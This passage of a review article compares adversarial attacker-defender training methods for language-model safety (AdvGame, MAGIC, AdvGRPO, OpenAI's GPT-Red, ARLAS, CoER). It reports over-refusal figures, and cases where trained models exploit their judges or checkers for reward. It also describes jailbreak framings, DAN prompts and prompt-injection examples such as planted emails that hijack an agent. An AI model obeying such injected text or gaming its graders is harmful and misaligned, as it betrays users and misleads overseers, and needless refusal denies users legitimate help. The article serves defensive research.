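The first objection also applies more strongly to SSP than to Self-RedTeam. All of SSP's 5,000 training goals are harmful, so a defender that refuses everything earns the maximum reward. On OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that sound unsafe, the trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of requests, while four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2%. Wang and colleagues give no rate for the undefended model, so it is unclear how much over-refusal the training added. The model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 79.5 to 72.6.

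## Separate attacker and defender models: AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO

Giving the attacker and the defender separate models removes the interference that La Malfa and colleagues attribute to shared weights. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also argue for separation in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, because a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted to do so is necessarily an unsafe defender. Their method, AdvGame, updates the two models at the same time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), update them in turns. All three papers include ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, and two of these test how much the attacker's learning contributes.

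### One round of AdvGame

A round starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak that is either plainly harmful or plainly benign. The attacker rewrites it twice. The defender, which sees only the rewritten prompts, answers each one twice. A third language model then judges the results:

1. It checks whether each rewritten prompt keeps the seed's meaning. The defender learns nothing from an unfaithful prompt, and a faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one.
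2. It picks the better of the defender's two answers to each faithful prompt. On a benign seed the more compliant answer wins, and on a harmful seed the better deflection wins.
3. It compares the winning answers to the two prompts and so decides which prompt served the attacker better.

A deflection engages with the user but steers the conversation towards safe, related information. For example, someone who asks how to make explosives might get an account of how mining companies control them. Under the judge's instructions, a flat refusal scores only 3 to 5 out of 10, so the defender can't earn top marks by refusing every harmful prompt.

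Each model then trains on its own winners and losers with DPO, a loss for preference pairs. Paulus and colleagues use what they call a pairwise judge, which reads two answers side by side and, in their published instructions, gives each a score from 0 to 10. A pointwise judge scores each answer alone.

Neither model writes its own training text. Slower copies do, and their weights are a moving average:

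new average = κ · old average + (1 − κ) · current weights

Munos and colleagues used the same technique in Nash-EMA. Paulus and colleagues report a decay rate of 0.95. If this is κ, as "decay rate" usually implies, the copies lag about 20 updates behind. In their printed formula, 0.95 is instead the weight on the current weights, which would make the averaging almost pointless, so this is probably a notation error. The averaged copies are also the final models.

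### Why gibberish should not win

In a zero-sum version of this game, the attacker would win whenever the defender's answer failed the defender's own standard. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy. A prompt that confused the defender into writing gibberish would count as a success, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. The attacker would learn to confuse the defender, and the defender would get little practice against real jailbreaks.

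AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. The attacker's goal is to make the defender comply on a harmful seed and deflect on a benign one. It therefore has to make the defender treat one kind of request as the other. The table uses invented scores to show the effect on a harmful seed.

| Defender's response | Deflection score | Compliance score | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, goals swapped |
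|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum reward gives the attacker as much for gibberish as for a harmful answer, whereas swapping the goals gives it no more for gibberish than for a failed attack. A non-zero-sum reward can encourage collusion, but the risk seems small here because the two models can raise their combined reward only by keeping the text readable. Their rewards add up to 9 for a readable response, whether or not the attack succeeds, and to 0 for gibberish.

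Paulus and colleagues report no run with a zero-sum reward, and the strength of their objection to one depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's classifier would presumably label gibberish a harmless answer. On a harmful prompt, Self-RedTeam's attacker would therefore still get a higher reward for a real jailbreak (2) than for gibberish (0). MAGIC also uses an essentially zero-sum reward based on a classifier's labels, and its defender improved substantially.

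Paulus and colleagues also prove that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, provided that each model has a separate adjustable probability for every possible text. The proof lets the defender's answer depend on the seed and on whether the seed is harmful, but the real defender is given neither. When a prompt could have come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each. The proof instead treats the defender's problem as independent of the attacker, which isn't true of the game the models actually play.

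### Safety, usefulness and over-refusal

Paulus and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used an abliterated copy (one modified to suppress refusals) as its attacker. Training ran for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, far more compute than Self-RedTeam needs. GPT-4o then judged the safety tests.

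In the table, DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks from the internet that tell a model to ignore its rules. XSTest contains harmless requests that use alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Linux process. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench ASR | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
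| WildJailbreak ASR | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN ASR | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Benign XSTest prompts answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

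The method made the Qwen model much safer, with only small losses elsewhere. Its score fell by 5.6 points on benign prompts that look like jailbreaks and by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval, but rose on Arena-Hard. The Llama model also became safer on HarmBench and WildJailbreak without becoming less capable, but it now refused or deflected about three in ten benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks. It answered more of the XSTest prompts than before, so it had become more likely to refuse prompts structured like attacks, rather than prompts with alarming words in general.

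Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write a wide range of benign prompts that provoke refusals. Their evidence is that Self-RedTeam shows the same gap between Llama and Qwen. But they trained the Self-RedTeam Llama baseline themselves from public code, and Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6% for their own Llama model on this test. The baseline is therefore poor evidence that the attacker was too weak, though that may still be the cause.

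Llama's attack success rate on DAN barely improved either. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, two defences that act on a model's internal activations, kept that rate at 1% or less on the slightly older Llama 3. A low attack success rate can be misleading if the model also refuses harmless prompts. LifelongSA, another method with separate attacker and defender models, had a rate of 1.3% on HarmBench's disguised attacks but answered only 11.2% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

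Attackers that adapt to the defender are a harder test. Besides PAIR, Paulus and colleagues used TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, and GCG, which uses the defender's own gradients to find a usually unreadable string of characters that triggers compliance. They also tried their trained attacker with ten prompts for each harmful request, and counted a success if at least one worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent on HarmBench requests.

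| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

The gains against PAIR and TAP are good evidence of robustness, because neither method was used in training. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the AdvGame defenders' results against it were within two points of Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so its defender never trains against the unreadable strings that GCG produces. Paulus and colleagues accept this overspecialisation as a limit of their approach.

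These scores can't be compared directly across papers. For the unmodified Qwen model, Paulus and colleagues measured a HarmBench ASR of 31.6%. Wen and colleagues, who use the classifier Qwen3Guard, measured 36.3%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, who use each benchmark's recommended classifier, measured 18.8%. On WildJailbreak, the three groups measured 69.6%, 70.1% and 85.9% respectively, so the group with the lowest HarmBench result had the highest result here. The choice of judge, and perhaps of prompts, can therefore change a score by more than the gap between some methods.

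### How much the attacker's learning contributed

Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with one part changed at a time. In the run with a frozen attacker, the attacker learned to follow the required format but not to write better jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
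| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker is important, and it did halve the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. But the defender trained against a frozen attacker achieved 82% to 99% of the full method's improvement, depending on the test. The judge and the averaging mattered more than training the attacker on all three tests. These appear to be single runs, so the 0.4-point difference on HarmBench could be random variation, but the 41-point loss on WildJailbreak without averaging is unlikely to be.

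The experiment with the pointwise judge shows signs of judge exploitation. Training rewards looked better than with the pairwise judge, but outside safety scores were worse. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the reward curves are not strictly comparable, because the two runs used different judges. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. A defender can probably inflate its score more easily when the judge is weak or has no second answer for comparison.

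Averaging may help because each side trains against a blend of its opponent's recent versions rather than only the latest one. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. Both explanations fit the theory of preference self-play, in which opponents that change more slowly reduce cycling, but nobody measured whether these models cycled. The finished model is also an average, so some of the benefit could come from smoothing the final weights.

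Averaging did not help when Paulus and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favors that response. When the averaged copies generated the text for GRPO, the attack success rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. DPO can learn from text that another model generated, whereas GRPO works best on the current model's own samples.

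GRPO was also unstable in these experiments. The defender's rewards fluctuated widely, and its performance on held-out prompts declined. On Llama, the GRPO version had the lowest attack success rates, 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of the benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or rewards might fix this, and the other two methods suggest they were right.

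### MAGIC trains the two sides in turns

MAGIC trains both models with GRPO but freezes one while the other learns. The defender trains first, and the two alternate every 15 steps. Wen and colleagues set a limit of 300 steps and stopped at step 200.

Wen and colleagues train the attacker on examples before adversarial training begins. Without this step, an ordinary model often refuses to act as the attacker. They took 8,800 disguised harmful prompts from SorryBench, which contains 440 requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, including role-play, slang, ciphers and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote reasoning that leads from each plain request to its disguised version. They added 20,000 benign prompts rewritten to look like attacks.

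During the contest, Wen and colleagues use Self-RedTeam's reward scheme. The defender has 1 point at stake for harmlessness and half a point for correctly refusing or answering. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, plus or minus half a point for its format.

Wen and colleagues claim a stronger safety guarantee than Self-RedTeam's. They use subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A best response can produce only answers with the highest possible reward. A safe fallback always earns at least 0, so every answer the defender might give must also earn at least 0, which is the theorem's definition of safe. This closes a gap in Self-RedTeam's proof, which allowed a defender to offset occasional unsafe answers with good ones.

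However, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. The proof never uses the attacker's strategy and assumes that the defender is already optimal on every prompt. In training, the defender practises only on prompts the attacker writes, so the theorem gives no reason to expect safe behaviour on other prompts.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ASR fell from 36.3% to 5.5% on HarmBench, from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. The share of benign jailbreak-like prompts it answered dropped only from 99.2% to 96.8%. Llama's answer rate on these prompts stayed at 96.8% while its HarmBench ASR fell from 21.3% to 1.7%, so over-refusal of the kind seen in AdvGame's Llama model is avoidable. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more usefulness, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 38.1% to 31.0% and its answer rate on XSTest from 93.6% to 88.8%.

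Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and scored these Qwen results, so the defender may have learned to exploit the judge. On HarmBench's plain requests, the attack success rate against the untrained 7-billion-parameter model is about 25% whether Qwen3Guard or GPT-4o does the scoring. After MAGIC training, it is 1.9% by Qwen3Guard's scoring and 13.4% by GPT-4o's. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring, but strictness alone should also have separated the judges on the untrained model. Self-RedTeam's defender trained with a different classifier and shows a similar gap, 4.7% against 19.4%, so the problem isn't specific to training with Qwen3Guard. Safety classifiers may miss the same kinds of harmful answers, and both defenders may have learned to exploit this. Alternatively, the harmful material may come after the first 512 tokens of the answer,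 which were all that Qwen3Guard received.

With GPT-4o as judge, PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, and TAP's from 63.8% to 35.6%. In the multi-turn X-Teaming attack, at least one of ten strategies worked on 85.4% of harmful behaviours, down from 94.9%. MAGIC outperformed Self-RedTeam against all three attacks, but its defender was still far from secure.

The ablations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complicate the case for a learning attacker. All figures are percentages.

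| Version | WildJailbreak ASR | Benign WildJailbreak answered | Benign XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen, prepared attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Attacker without preparation | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full method | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

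The full method has the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions, so the attacker's learning did not make this defender safer on WildJailbreak. It did make the defender better at recognizing benign prompts that look like jailbreaks. The version with no attacker refused half of these prompts, while the full method answered nearly all of them. This is probably because MAGIC's attacker also earns points when the defender refuses a benign prompt. As the attacker keeps finding new ways to provoke such refusals, the defender gets more practice at avoiding them.

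This differs from AdvGame, where freezing the attacker raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. But AdvGame's frozen attacker had learned only a format, while MAGIC's had already been trained on 20 ways of disguising a request. A frozen attacker with varied attacks may provide most of the safety training by itself.

The preparation also made the attacks more varied. Wen and colleagues had a larger model sort the attacker's prompts into categories throughout training. An unprepared attacker gradually concentrated on a few strategies, while a prepared one began using strategies that were rare or missing in its examples. It also combined old strategies, for instance by adding a role-play and then translating the whole prompt into French.

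To measure progress, Wen and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early, the defender caught up, and the results then settled into what they interpret as an equilibrium. In a separate test on 600 harmful seeds, the finished attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen model, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. It also beat the untrained attacker against Llama, Mistral and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But against its own defender it succeeded only 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. Training had stopped giving the attacker any advantage over the defender it was supposed to challenge, which is closer to partial disengagement than the word "equilibrium" suggests.

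### AdvGRPO gives the attacker a head start

AdvGRPO deals with disengagement more directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They therefore strengthen the attacker before the two models compete. A similar asymmetry caused disengagement in Cartlidge's populations, but he addressed it by rewarding the stronger side less.

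GRPO gets no gradient from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Suppose each group has eight attempts, and the reward is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails. If 1% of attacks succeed, about 92% of groups contain no success, compared with about 6% if 30% succeed. AdvGRPO's rewards are graded between 0 and 1, so identical scores are rarer in practice, but when all the scores in a group are near zero, the differences may be mostly noise from the judge.

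The curriculum first trains the attacker alone for up to 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. This raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker's single-turn success rate on HarmBench from 33.0% to 79.5%. Removing a model's refusals alone was not enough, since an abliterated Llama model succeeded only 14.0% of the time. That result gives some support to the idea that AdvGame's Llama attacker was weak.

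Co-training then pairs the prepared attacker with an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. The two take turns of 10 steps for up to 500 steps, and GPT-4.1 scores the results. The attack reward is

a · (c + d) / 200

where a rates how closely the response matches the harmful request, c rates how harmful it is and d how detailed, each from 0 to 10. An irrelevant response scores 0 however detailed it is. The defender receives 1 minus this reward on harmful requests. On benign requests, which make up half of its training, it earns a reward for relevant and detailed answers, so refusing everything doesn't pay.

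The attacker also earns a prompt reward for staying faithful to the request, following its assigned strategy and writing clearly. Combining the two rewards causes a problem when one varies much more than the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that a batch contains only four attacks, with the scores below, and that the prompt reward counts half as much as the attack reward.

| Attack | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
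|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.06 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.94 | −0.45 |

If GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, attacks 1 and 3 have almost the same advantage, and the better prompt hardly matters. AdvGRPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the weighted results and normalizes again across the batch. This gives the better prompt a clear effect on the advantage, but it also enlarges small differences that are only noise. The change should matter mainly for the attacker, since each group of defender responses has only one kind of reward.

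Training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker reduced the defender's ASR from 18.8% to 8.1% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 31.7% on WildJailbreak. Training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced the rates further, to 4.7% and 21.2%. The larger attacker also made the defender more cautious, so that it answered 88.8% of benign jailbreak-like prompts, compared with 95.6% with the smaller one and 99.2% before training.

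Bullwinkel and colleagues say their AdvGRPO defenders match AdvGame on HarmBench and answer more of XSTest's benign prompts. However, they copied AdvGame's scores from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. Before adversarial training, the model answered 95.6% of XSTest's benign prompts in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper and 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues' paper. Training lowered AdvGame's score by 1.2 points, while AdvGRPO's score did not fall with the smaller attacker and fell by 2.0 points with the larger one. AdvGRPO's apparent advantage of 12 to 14 points therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in starting scores.

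For the ablations, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each version three times for 300 steps. The table gives the mean attack success rate in percent and the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
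| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Every change made the average worse, and starting with an untrained attacker did the most harm on all three tests. But the results varied too widely for three runs to measure these differences reliably. On WildJailbreak, the untrained attacker made a 10-point difference, which is only about one standard error. The HarmBench difference is slightly better evidence because it is about two standard errors.

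Disengagement was also not complete with the untrained attacker. Its defender still reached 7.1% on HarmBench, compared with 18.8% before any training, so it learned a good deal even from weak attacks. All the versions trained stably, so no single component explains why GRPO worked here after failing for Paulus and colleagues. The reason could be that the two groups used different judges or reward formulas, or that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained small adapters instead of full models.

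AdvGRPO's remaining weakness is that its attackers settle on a few framings, most often a request for help with a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of making the attacker's wording less predictable. One made the wording somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the other had little effect on variety or success rate. The attacker's range of strategies stayed narrow with both methods.

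They attribute the collapse to GRPO, which rewards whatever framing already works. However, they ran this comparison against a frozen GPT-4.1. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker facing a frozen defender also repeated one tactic, while an attacker facing a learning defender had to use several. Co-training might therefore preserve more variety than this comparison suggests. The defender's results still point to a real gap, since about a quarter of DAN prompts succeeded after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop co-training once the attack reward levels off, because further steps risk fitting the defender to the attacker's few remaining strategies.

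## Many opponents at once: GPT-Red and training against prompt injection

The Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO attackers each settled on a handful of tactics. OpenAI tried to avoid this by training one attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders at once. The training deals mainly with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an agent to summarize unread emails, and one of them tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger.

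In an indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak. In a direct injection, the person chatting with the model tries to override instructions from the developer who set it up. Injections are often easier to judge than jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or revealed the password. An agent can't succeed by refusing everything, since it still has to finish the user's task.

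### Archives, averages and leagues

The standard remedies for cycling and forgetting all bring back old opponents, but they preserve different things. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed an archive that stores the best individual of each generation, and later opponents must face a sample of its members. The archive preserves tests, so in the earlier example with three disguises, a defender that lost its guard against role-play would lose reward as soon as training drew an old role-play attacker. But an archive can't supply an attack that no past attacker found, or give a defender the capacity to maintain more than one guard.

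Fictitious play, which dates from the early 1950s, preserves the balance between strategies. Each side responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far:

D_{t+1} = best response to (A_1 + … + A_t)/t

Suppose the attacker has used role-play 50 times, translation 30 times and the cipher 20 times, most recently the cipher. A defender that responds to the latest attack guards against the cipher and covers 20% of past attacks, while one that responds to the average guards against role-play and covers 50%. If both sides keep responding to each other's average, each side's record approaches one third for each option, which is the equilibrium. The averages converge to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but the newest strategy may not, as in preference self-play. With neural networks, developers approximate the average by drawing past versions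 at random. AdvGame's moving average takes fewer resources but keeps only a blend of recent versions.

Training against a league of opponents keeps pressure on particular weaknesses. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, trained its main players alongside "exploiters", which were trained only to find flaws in the others. It also chose opponents more often if the learner still lost to them. If the odds of choosing an opponent are weighted by (1 − the learner's win rate)², one that the learner beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

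### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red relies more on variety among its opponents than on a record of everything it has met. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop that works roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and a place to put it, usually the output of a tool.
2. The attacker sees part of the situation, typically the user's latest message and the original content of that place. It tests candidate attacks on the defender and revises them.
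3. The attacker submits a final version. If automatic checks find it invalid, for example because it breaks a required format, the attacker's reward is 0.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Both models then update.

The test queries in step 2 return the defender's actions and often the probabilities it gave to its words. In a separate experiment with a frozen attacker, refining one attack over several queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

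Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. They call it the largest published safety run of its kind, but they don't give the absolute amount of compute, the reward values, the number of defenders in the final run, or how many of those defenders were still learning. In the abstract, they describe defenders that train simultaneously, but in their account of the final run they mention only "a suite of past defender models", up to GPT-5.5. If most of these were frozen, the run was closer to training against a fixed set of opponents than to co-training.

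OpenAI explains in *GPT-Red* (2026), its July 15 announcement, that it keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use the malicious skills the attacker learned. La Malfa and colleagues worried about interference between roles, which is a different reason for separation.

In December 2025, OpenAI had described a simpler arrangement for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and let it try each candidate injection in a simulator, which returned the agent's reasoning and actions. When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained an updated agent against it and strengthened other safeguards. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

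The Atlas procedure resembles MAGIC's alternating turns, but it moves at the pace of product updates. GPT-Red adds a collection of defenders and a much wider range of tasks, including coding, email and document search. OpenAI published no success rates for the Atlas attacker, so readers cannot tell how much these additions improved the attacker. *PIPETTE* (2026), a later paper on agent defences, keeps the two sides further apart. The defending side first collects attacks offline against the agent's starting version, then trains the agent on them.

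### Signs of cycling, collapse and judge exploitation

In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues call these dynamics healthy, but an attacker cycling through old tactics would produce the same curve. They provide better evidence of progress by playing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, which would not happen if they were only cycling. The defenders' resistance to held-out direct injections also rose fairly steadily, which is evidence against serious forgetting.

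The same small-scale experiments include a comparison of self-play with training against frozen attackers. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust, whether or not the frozen attackers could make test queries. However, the frozen attackers were ordinary models instructed to attack, with no training for it. A frozen copy of a trained attacker would be a fairer control, especially since a frozen but prepared attacker provided most of the safety gain in MAGIC. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison at GPT-Red's full scale.

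The case for using many defenders is mostly qualitative. With a single defender, attackers often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. An early attacker trained against nine frozen defenders found attacks that worked on one but did not always work on the other eight, so it had apparently learned to look for each defender's weakness. This also suggests that the defenders need to differ, because the same attack would work on nine copies with the same flaw.

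Some attackers also got rewarded by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which can happen even when the judge is a program. In one example, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

### What the figures for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 measure

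OpenAI's best-known result for GPT-Red comes from a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older model. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and does not say how many attempts the human red-teamers made or how many hours they spent.

The gap between GPT-Red and the human red-teamers also has several causes. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, this comparison is the best evidence that its training helped, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training against defenders that were also learning. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still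 find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI also built GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 Sol, its next production model, harder to attack. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first and then used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against a fixed opponent, although GPT-Red had itself been trained through self-play. The table gives OpenAI's main results.

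| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest direct-injection benchmark | Six times fewer failures | Best production model of four months earlier |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed | No matching figure given |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted | GPT-5.1, 5.2% resisted |
| Competition replica, with GPT-Red attacking | Under 4% succeed | Earlier models from GPT-5.3 on, all higher |
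| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domains | Over 50% and up to 89% resisted | No matching figure given |

OpenAI does not name the model behind the sixfold improvement. The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5, but that model dates from late April, less than three months before the announcement. The ratio also does not show the actual failure rates, since drops from 60% to 10% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold.

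OpenAI reported all of these results itself, and none isolates GPT-Red's contribution. Isolating it would require comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Comparing successive models is not enough, because they differ in many other ways and several earlier ones had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. OpenAI also reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for over-refusal, but gives no figures for either.

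The held-out results are lower partly by design. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Errors in the labels and rewards also keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Even so, these results are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% figure, which was measured on attacks from the same model that wrote the training data.

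A 0.05% success rate also offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison (2026), a software developer who was writing about prompt injection in 2022, agrees that this kind of training appears to make attacks much harder. But he warns that even 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a more sophisticated attack, and advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

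Wallace and colleagues expect a "flywheel", in which each more robust model provides a better training signal for the next attacker. Disengagement could work against this, because an attacker that faced only GPT-5.6 would succeed too rarely to learn which attacks were better. Training against older, weaker defenders as well would still give the attacker some signal, and the detailed feedback from test queries might too, but attacks that beat only older models may do little to make the next model more robust.

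### ARLAS keeps every past attacker

Academic groups have tested more directly whether keeping old opponents helps. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains an agent to complete tasks on web pages while an attacker inserts text into those pages. The agent holds invented private details, such as a password. If it leaks any of them, the attacker earns 1 and the agent loses 1. If it completes the task without a leak, the agent earns 1 and the attacker loses 1. If it fails the task without a leak, both lose 1.

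Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but the last of these outcomes is not zero-sum. Like AdvGame's swapped goals, that outcome gives the attacker nothing extra for merely confusing the agent.

Both models first imitate successful episodes from larger models, since untrained attackers and agents rarely succeed. During co-training, the agent trains against attackers drawn uniformly from all saved versions, while the attacker trains against only the latest agent. The attacker therefore earns no reward for repeating an attack that works only on an outdated agent.

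In the ablation, the agent trains against only the latest attacker. Wang and colleagues tested the agents, all based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, against four attackers trained with different methods. The average attack success rate was 12% for the agent trained with the full archive, 15% for the one trained without it and 19% for the original model. One of the four attackers came from ARLAS itself, which gave the ARLAS agent the advantage of a familiar opponent.

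On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark for tool-using agents, the rates were 5.4% with the archive, 6.6% without it and 6.3% for the original model. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical. But their adaptation of SPAG, the method from the word-game experiments, also reached 5.4% without an archive. The archive probably helped, but it isn't the only way to reach that rate.

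Uniform sampling may have limited the benefit. If the archive gains one attacker per iteration, then over 15 iterations the agent does about 22% of its practice against the first attacker and about 0.4% against the last. It therefore practices least against the strongest attacks. AlphaStar's weighting would correct this by giving the agent more practice against the attackers that still beat it.

### CoER keeps old opponents for both sides

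*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker as well as the defender against old opponents. The attacker can insert text several times during one task and change its approach after seeing what the agent did. Half of the pairings in training use an old opponent, 40% match the two current models, and 10% use fixed attacks. The system keeps four old versions of each side and favors those with high rewards across seven types of task. It can therefore drop a weak old attacker, along with any tactic that only that attacker used.

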